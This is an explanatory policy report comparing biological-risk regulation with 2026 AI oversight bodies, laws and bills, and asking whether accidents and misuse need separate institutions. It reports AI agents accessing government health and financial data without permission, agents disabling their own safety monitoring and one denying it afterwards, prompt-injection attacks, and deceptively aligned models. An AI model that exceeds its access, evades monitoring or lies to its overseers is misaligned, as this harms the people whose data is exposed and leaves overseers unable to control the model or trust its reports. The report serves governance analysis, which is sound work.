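# Should AI governance use separate institutions for accidents and for malicious actors?

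## What accident risk and malicious-actor risk are, and how institutions can divide them

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, company policies and international agreements meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Harm can be accidental, when a system fails or does something nobody wanted, or malicious, when someone uses a working system to hurt people. Whether one institution should handle both is an open question. One reason to separate them is that the people who understand failures tend to be engineers and testers, while those who understand attackers tend to come from policing and intelligence. But both groups would be watching the same companies and models, which favors a single institution. Regulators of biological research have faced the same choice since the 1970s, because a laboratory can leak a dangerous germ by mistake and a worker can steal one.

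### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Accident risk is the risk of unintended harm from error, equipment failure or an AI system acting in ways nobody intended. In August 2003, for example, a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, while working with West Nile virus. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), the student's samples also contained the SARS virus, and investigators found poor record-keeping, defective equipment and too little training. The student had exposed 84 people, none of whom fell ill.

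One AI example is from Australia, where in 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision) entered a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Sandle (2026) reported in *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents* that the government launched an urgent review. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* covered a similar case in the United States, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, described four others that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of the newly disclosed incidents as critical and had taken months to discover them.

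Malicious-actor risk, which people in AI policy usually call misuse, is the risk that a person, group or state deliberately uses a technology to do harm. The best-known laboratory case is the anthrax letters of 2001, when someone posted spores to American politicians, infecting 22 people and killing five. Investigators attributed the attack to a researcher who took a sample from the laboratory where he worked and grew more of it (Manheim and Lewis, 2022, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*). For AI, the everyday case is fraud. Scammers clone the voice of an executive or a family member and talk the victim into transferring money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites executives who authorised transfers of millions.

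Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It has no laboratory equivalent, because a test tube can't pursue aims. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. It had learned to go to that spot, although it had seemed to be learning to collect coins. A more worrying case came in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing other tasks, and one of them afterwards denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent but had no satisfying explanation, so misalignment is only one possibility.

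Misalignment counts as accident risk because no human wants the harm. It is an atypical accident risk, though, because the usual defences against it (monitoring, restricted permissions, checks on whether reports are true) are much closer to how a bank guards against dishonest employees than to how it deals with a leaking roof.

In biology, biosafety covers measures that protect people and the environment from accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, such as requiring technicians to do any work likely to splash or spray inside an enclosed cabinet. Biosecurity covers measures that prevent people from stealing, diverting or deliberately releasing these agents, or misusing knowledge about them. Background checks on anyone who handles anthrax are an example. An AI developer does something like biosafety when it tests an agent in a sealed-off environment before giving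 it real accounts, and something like biosecurity when it offers a risky model only to vetted users.

Many measures help prevent both accidents and deliberate misuse. For example, American biosafety guidance restricts access to many laboratories while work is in progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). These restrictions keep out thieves as well as visitors who might get infected.

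### Where loss of control falls

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts wrote with advisers from over 30 countries, is the nearest thing the field has to an agreed map of the risks. Bengio and colleagues sort them into three categories:

- Malicious use covers scams and fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and also loss of control.
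- Systemic risks arise from widespread use across society and the economy. The examples are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Classifying it as a malfunction makes sense if the cause is misalignment, which Bengio and colleagues regard as the more common concern. But they also note that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice or perhaps from a sincere belief that AI systems should be free of human restrictions. An attacker can also cause what looks to the user like a malfunction. The discussion of reliability includes attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page then acts against its own user.

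The survey acknowledges that its categories overlap. This does little harm in a scientific survey, but an agency has to assign each case to someone. If an agency copied the survey's headings into its organisation chart, its safety engineers would be responsible for loss of control but would depend on the security staff to tell them about sabotage. Systemic risks, which some writers call structural, would not clearly belong to either office.

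### What "separate" can mean

People who want separate institutions for accidents and misuse may mean different things. They may want two laws, or two agencies under one law. A single agency can still keep two budgets, so that money for accident prevention isn't moved to counter-terrorism after a scare. Its inspectors can specialise or cover both. It can also run one channel for incident reports or two. This choice is important because, with two channels, a technician who must decide whether a missing vial is a counting error or a theft before knowing whom to call may not call anyone. At the smallest scale, the agency can choose which teams work together.

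A system can combine accident risk and malicious-actor risk on one of these points and separate them on another. The American select agent program, which controls a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, does both. Its current form rests on a single 2002 law, and the same agency reviews all of a laboratory's plans, but the laboratory must write one plan for biosafety and another for biosecurity. Two federal departments run the program, and they divide the work by whether an agent threatens people or threatens crops and livestock, not by intent. Whether the program counts as "separate" therefore depends on which part of it is meant.

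There are three main designs for governing accident risk and misuse. The first uses a separate institution for each risk, with its own mandate, budget and staff. The second uses a single institution that sets rules, inspects and takes reports for both risks, without separate divisions for accidental and intentional harm. The third uses one regulator with two divisions, which keeps a protected budget for each risk and must check how every rule for one risk affects the other.

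### Why biology is the comparison

In biology, the same laboratory, organism or even worker can be the source of either accidental or deliberate harm. Anthrax sent deliberately through the post killed five people in 2001. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists three accidental escapes of anthrax, including one in which a US military laboratory shipped live cultures after failing to kill them completely. *Salmonella* bacteria cause more of the recorded laboratory infections than any other pathogen, and in 1984 the Rajneeshee sect in the United States used *Salmonella* to poison 751 people.

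Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether an event was an accident or a malicious act. Manheim and Lewis include several cases in which specimens went missing, among them anthrax samples and mice infected with plague. Either inventory errors or theft could explain these losses. *From pandemics to preparedness* (2025) gives an outbreak of bacterial dysentery among laboratory workers as an example of the danger from insiders, although such an outbreak would at first look like an ordinary laboratory infection.

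### How often each harm happens

Accidents are far more frequent than attacks by every available count. Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, media reports and online databases for 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. The infections came from 51 pathogens, and 69% were due to mistakes in procedure. They also found 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got out of containment through human error or an engineering failure. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), covered the period up to 2024 and counted 712 infections from 250 reports.

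A single *Salmonella* outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of the 309 infections. The worst event of the period barely adds to that count because most of its victims were outside the laboratory. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, *Brucella* bacteria escaped, and 10,528 people became infected, about 34 times the number of laboratory infections that Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide over two decades.

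They are also certainly too low. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects American reporting more than American carelessness. Many more incidents are recorded where laboratories report to a central office. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) cites 639 releases reported to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 involved an infection, and nobody died. Most of the rest were near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, which a search of journals and newspapers will hardly ever find.

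Far fewer deliberate attacks are on record. Manheim and Lewis list 71 accidental and deliberate incidents involving highly dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. By the labels in their table, six were deliberate: two uses by governments in southern Africa, two government programs that tested weapons on people, and two acts of terrorism. All four government cases rest on allegations, some better supported than others. Looser definitions give larger numbers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites 24 crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, but many of these were hoaxes or threats, and only one of the terrorist incidents, the anthrax letters, killed anybody. *Going Viral*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports 38 biological cases among more than 200,000 terrorist events from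 1970 to 2019.

The studies cover different years and use different criteria, so a ratio of their figures would be misleading, but the general direction is hard to dispute. Secrecy affects the data on both accidents and weapons programs, because laboratories fear losing funding if they report an accident and governments hide programs that a treaty forbids.

Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that laboratory accidents are the most common type of event, but much less inclined to think they are the most worrying. The two largest disasters in their table also don't fit neatly into either category. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk because a filter was missing, killing more than 100 people. The leak was an accident, but it happened inside an illegal weapons program. In 1977, a strain of influenza infected millions of people. Researchers are nearly certain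 that human action introduced it, but they do not know whether the cause was a vaccine trial, a laboratory leak or a deliberate release. A regulator that divided its money according to the number of past cases would spend almost nothing on deliberate release, and there have been too few attacks to show whether that would be safe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Software can be copied at almost no cost. Pathogens multiply too, but growing and spreading them takes skill and equipment, and even well-funded attackers have failed at it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with far greater resources than nearly any terrorist group, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 and failed. Controlling who holds the samples therefore greatly reduces the risk in biology. Such control is much less effective for an AI model once the developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training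 that the model runs on. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can remove the safeguards and run the model where no one is monitoring it.

AI systems can also act by themselves, and regulators of biology have no experience with that. Anthrax spores in a freezer do nothing until somebody spills or mails them, so biological rules need to deal only with careless and hostile people. An AI agent can take an action that no person chose, and if it enters someone's computer, the owner will see something very like a deliberate break-in.

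The third difference is who funds the research, and it may matter most for the choice of institution. Much of American biological oversight works through grants. Universities follow the rules because they would otherwise lose federal funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that privately funded research generally falls outside these policies. Private companies fund most work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the infrastructure. A government can't enforce rules on that privately funded work by threatening to withdraw grants. The select agent rules are the exception among the American schemes. They carry legal penalties and apply to both private and public laboratories, which makes them the closest precedent for AI on this point.

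### Four biological regimes

Three of the four regimes in the table below are American, and the fourth is a treaty. The last row covers dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also do harm. It includes the disputed kind of gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more dangerous.

| Regime | Year | Risk it was written for | Who runs it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
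| NIH Guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA | 1976 | Accidents | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), through biosafety committees at each institution | Institutions that receive NIH money for such research, including their projects with other funding |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975 | Deliberate use | The member states, with no inspectorate | States that have joined |
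| Select agent rules | 2002 law | Theft and misuse, with accidents covered too | CDC and the US Department of Agriculture | Anyone in the United States who holds, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin |
| US policy on dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Released in 2024, to replace policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 | Both | Research institutions and federal funding agencies, with review by the federal department for the riskiest work | Federal agencies and the researchers they fund |

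## How AI oversight divides the two risks in 2026

None of the main public bodies that oversee frontier models deals only with accidents or only with misuse. Most cover both, usually in a single list of dangers, and few of their rules depend on whether anyone intended the harm. But they do lean one way or the other. The British and American institutes moved towards security in 2025, while lawmakers in late 2026 were paying more attention to models that act against their developers' wishes.

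### The United Kingdom changes a name

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute's main job was to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government explained in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. It gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, all of which are misuse.

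The institute added a criminal misuse team when it changed its name. The team works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and one of its first subjects was how to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. These are sensible partners for work on attacks, but they know much less about why software fails by accident.

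The institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with those subjects through other programmes, such as a competition that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. Bias is usually unintended, so the excluded work mostly concerned accidents. It may not have been a large part of the institute's work. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said that its work would not change. If they were right, the government changed the institute's public image more than its programme.

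Kyle's letter also left room for misalignment. Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government could not afford to ignore them. The institute did keep working on this. In April 2025 it published a set of tests for whether an AI agent could copy itself onto other computers, and in July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, still listed deceptive alignment among the institute's research subjects in July 2026, alongside misuse. (A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want only because it is hiding different aims.)

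According to the same entry, the renaming broadened the institute's mandate, adding cyber threats and hostile uses to the original work on safety. This is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's account, in which security was part of the work from the start. On either account, the institute took on more misuse work and kept its research on loss of control.

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the large AI companies, objected to the change for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), feared that the institute would check frontier models only superficially "under the banner of security" and so help to clear them for military use before they were ready. Such models have security flaws of their own, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release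 that announced the change also announced a government agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A different government unit had negotiated that agreement, so the conflict of interest was indirect, but her concern was understandable.

Her objection concerns both accidents and misuse. The vulnerabilities she describes are engineering mistakes, and they matter because an enemy could exploit them. A security institute that neglected ordinary reliability would therefore be bad at security too.

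The institute has little formal power. The OECD entry classes it as an advisory body. It tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others before and after release, and depends on the companies' cooperation to do so.

### The American center and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States made a similar change a few months later. As Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted in June 2025, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also asked the center to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. Developers take part in its tests voluntarily.

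This mandate prioritises misuse more clearly than the British one, but the center's work shows that it is hard to study attackers without studying failures. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. One test measured how often agents abandoned their user's task to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model did so 12 times as often as agents built on the American models in the comparison. The center treated this as a security finding. The attack requires someone to plant the instructions, but it works because of a defect in how the agent decides whom to obey, so a safety engineer would also want to know about it.

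The center had no law of its own, and in 2026 members of Congress tried to give it one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that would establish the center in law. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, who would oversee evaluations of American AI systems and of competitors' systems.

In October the White House launched another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Force is therefore studying misuse and loss of control together. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon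 official, to set up ways of reporting incidents.

The Force therefore covers both risks, but its leaders come from intelligence and defence. That could affect which incidents get reported to it. If the reporting channel stays at the Pentagon, an engineer whose agent has done something embarrassing but harmless will have to report it to people who usually deal with foreign enemies. Still, the Force has taken some action on accidents. By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

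### The European Union's single list

The European Union has the most detailed rules for frontier models, and they address accident risk and misuse together. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the model is capable enough for its failures or misuse to affect society as a whole. The Act's preamble mentions both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers.

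A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way of showing that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are not. The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyber offence, which means help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks
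- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

Three of the four risks are mostly about misuse, and loss of control is mostly about misalignment. But the code defines the weapons category as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents", so it could cover a model that gave a careless chemist bad advice as well as one that helped a terrorist. For every risk on the list, the developer has to consider what the model can do, what it tends to do, and the conditions in which people will use it. The same assessment therefore covers both a model's tendency to deceive and how easily an outsider could remove its safeguards.

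The rules on incidents follow the same approach. A signatory must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Cybersecurity breaches include the removal of a model's weights from the company's computers, and the five-day deadline applies whether a thief took the weights or the model copied itself out. This seems right, since the company may not know in the first few days which happened.

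The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of existing bodies, the AI Office therefore comes closest to being a single institution with real powers over both risks.

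### California and New York

American states legislated before Congress did. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois and describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has been in force the longest. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that the way the state implements it will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

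SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could cause the harm by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

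The weapons clause covers misuse, the clause on evading control covers misalignment and other accidents, and the clause on unsupervised conduct covers both. A criminal might tell an agent to hack a bank and then leave it unsupervised, or an agent given a harmless task might hack the bank without being told to. California's definition depends on what the model does, so the law applies without anyone having to establish which of these happened.

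A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

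In California, developers report both stolen model weights and deceptive models to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The two reports go to the same agency even though security staff deal with theft and alignment researchers deal with deceptive models. Developers have 15 days to report, but if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police or a public safety agency. The shorter deadline applies whether or not anyone intended harm.

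The weak point of California's definition is that it requires harm. Of the four kinds of incident, only deception by the model counts without injury or damage. If someone steals a model's weights and has not yet used them, the developer need not report the theft as a critical safety incident. Nor would it have to report an agent that entered a government computer system without permission, as happened in Australia in 2026, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. If a biological regulator used the same definition, laboratories would not have to report near misses.

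New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature bring it close to California's law, and the two laws now define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in much the same way. Unlike California's, New York's incident reports will go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already enforces cybersecurity rules on them. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

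Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the federal draft of June 2026 with the two state laws and finds that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. The draft would therefore have covered more near misses than the state laws, but it left out the case of a model that deceives its developer, which is the state laws' clearest provision on misalignment. A legislator could fix both gaps without separating accidents from misuse.

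California may soon go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and the state published in November. The report recommends independent monitors in the laboratories, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. A cap on self-improvement is mainly a precaution against losing control of AI, rather than against terrorists or fraudsters.

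### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In their comparison, none gives accidents to one agency and misuse to another. The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers and how closely they deal with models that act on their own.

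The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any substantial later modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, gives the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are the same as California's and apply equally to accidents and attacks. Developers would have to register, publish a safety framework, undergo yearly audits and report incidents by set deadlines. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent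 catastrophic risk.

Later events shifted the bill's focus towards accidents. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least demanding of the three bills. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

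The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations to check the models. A licence applies to the model as a whole, and the licensing authority can refuse it because the model would help a bomb-maker or is unreliable. But a licence required only for release comes too late for some accidents. Criminals outside the company generally can't use a model until it is released or stolen, whereas a misaligned model can do damage while the company is still using it internally.

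Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

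It is also the only one of the three in which their comparison identifies a rule that depends on intent. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's computer when nobody had asked it to. If a criminal had told the agent to break in, this provision would presumably not apply, and the victim would have to rely on other law. Courts would have to decide what counts as unintended, which could be difficult if, for example, a user gave an agent a vague instruction and the agent chose an illegal way to carry it out.

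In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs explained the bill by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. The sponsors were evidently thinking about accidents, although a ban on releasing unacceptably dangerous models would also help against misuse. The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

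According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. If one of them passes, a developer may have to report the same incident to emergency managers in California, a financial regulator in New York and the federal Commerce Department. These institutions would be divided by territory, and each would receive reports of both accidents and malicious use.

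### How developers divide the risks

Much of this regulation depends on documents the companies write themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. A framework lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. How a developer sorts its risks therefore affects what the regulator sees.

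Google DeepMind separates the two risks by intent. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has one set of capability levels for misuse, covering weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It treats misalignment separately, with a more tentative approach that relies on monitoring the model for signs that it is undermining human control. Models that could speed up AI research have their own heading, because they could be dangerous if stolen and also if they acted on their own.

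OpenAI sorts dangers by capability and separates misuse from misalignment only in its safeguards. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For models that reach a high level of capability, it describes one group of safeguards against malicious users, such as blocking suspicious accounts, and another against a misaligned model, such as limiting what an agent can do without human approval.

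Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, comes closest to a single scheme for both risks. It has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by the model itself, and for automated research, and the company assesses all three together in regular risk reports.

OpenAI's arrangement is probably the most useful of the three as an example for a regulator. A test of how well a model can hack gives the same result whether a criminal or the model itself might do the hacking, so a company needs to run it only once. The safeguards are less interchangeable, because banning a malicious user does nothing about a model that misbehaves for everyone. These frameworks are company documents, however, and a developer can rewrite its own much more easily than Congress can change a law.

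The table sets out the public bodies, with the three federal bills in the last row because none of them is law.

| Body | Risks covered | Powers | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Both, with more emphasis on misuse since 2025 | Tests models with the developers' cooperation and advises the government | The institute, where developers choose to share information |
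| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mainly misuse and threats from foreign AI systems | Voluntary testing and guidance | No compulsory reports |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Both: cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control | Commissions risk assessments and has told developers to hire outside auditors | Emil Michael is setting up the channel |
| EU AI Office | Both, in one list of four systemic risks | Since August 2026, the Commission can demand information, test models, restrict them and fine developers | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
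| California, under SB 53 | Both, if the harm could be catastrophic | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police when lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Both, with definitions close to California's | Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
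| Proposed regulator in the US Commerce Department | Both, with special attention to self-improvement in the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts | Blocking dangerous models under all three bills, licensing under MONITOR, evaluators inside companies under SAFE AI | FRONTIER and SAFE AI would make reporting compulsory |

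## The case for separate institutions

No government in the table above has given accidents to one agency and misuse to another. The case for doing so comes largely from work on other subjects, such as terrorism, aviation and the economics of bureaucracy. It has four parts. Unlike faults, attackers adapt to defences. The two risks need different remedies. Preventing accidents depends on openness, while preventing misuse depends on secrecy. Finally, an agency with one job is easier to hold to account.

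### Attackers adapt

Engineers can count how often a type of bolt cracks, work out when to replace it and publish the result without affecting the rate at which the bolts crack. If a bank published similar figures on which of its branches robbers were most likely to attack, robbers could read them and choose another branch.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between accidents and malicious actors with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the message, and sends it along. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if noise has corrupted the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But anyone can calculate a checksum, so a person who deliberately alters the message can replace the old checksum with one that matches, and the receiver won't notice. Even thorough testing against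 random noise would not reveal this weakness. To detect deliberate changes, the sender and receiver must share a secret key and use it in the calculation.

Lin and his co-authors define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. They suggest that regulation could be divided the same way, with pre-release testing for safety and cybersecurity standards for security. Their formal definition of security covers only attacks on the AI system itself, so it would exclude fraud committed with voice-cloning software that works as designed, although some of their examples include that sort of misuse.

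The same difference affects how a government should spend money. Engineers usually estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a failure by the harm it would do, and the US Department of Homeland Security applied a version of this method to terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how it can go wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He would then pick the middle one, and the ranking would be wrong because he knew about it.

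Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, an attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Under the standard method, the defender predicts that the attacker will choose B and so should protect heavily against B.

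But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance he learns that it will, in which case he goes ahead. Otherwise he switches to A. Protecting only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The defender who followed the standard method calculated correctly but assumed that the attacker would know no more than he did.

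*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) uses a simple mathematical model to show more generally that a defender against chance should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, while a defender against an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. A regulator that used one formula for both risks would therefore get at least one of them wrong. Brown and Cox also point out that deterrence has no place in the analysis of engineering failures, but convincing terrorists that an attack will fail may stop them from trying.

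All this supports using failure statistics and testing against accidents, and intelligence work and limits on access against misuse. Misalignment counts as an accident risk but does not fit this division, because a model that hides its aims may behave well in tests, and failure statistics would then be as misleading as they are about terrorists.

### Different dangers, different remedies

Google DeepMind has dealt with this by dividing the risks more finely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches the most skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that determines which defences will work.

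| Risk | What defines it | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Testing for dangerous abilities, restricting who can use them, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights from theft |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Better human oversight during training, then monitoring and limited permissions in case the training fails |
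| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | More capable systems, automatic checks on each action, gradual release, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | A separate solution for each problem, often a new norm or institution |

An AI system that overloads a power line because nobody told it the line needed repair has made a mistake. If it knew the line needed repair and overloaded it anyway, it was misaligned. "Knowing" here covers any cause of the harm that lies in the model or its training, even one the model could not report. A system that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned by this definition, so the bias research that the British government moved out of its AI institute would count as work on misalignment.

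The strategies differ because each addresses a different weakness. For misuse, the company adds defences only once a model is capable enough to help someone do serious harm, then has a team of experts pose as malicious users and try to get past those defences.

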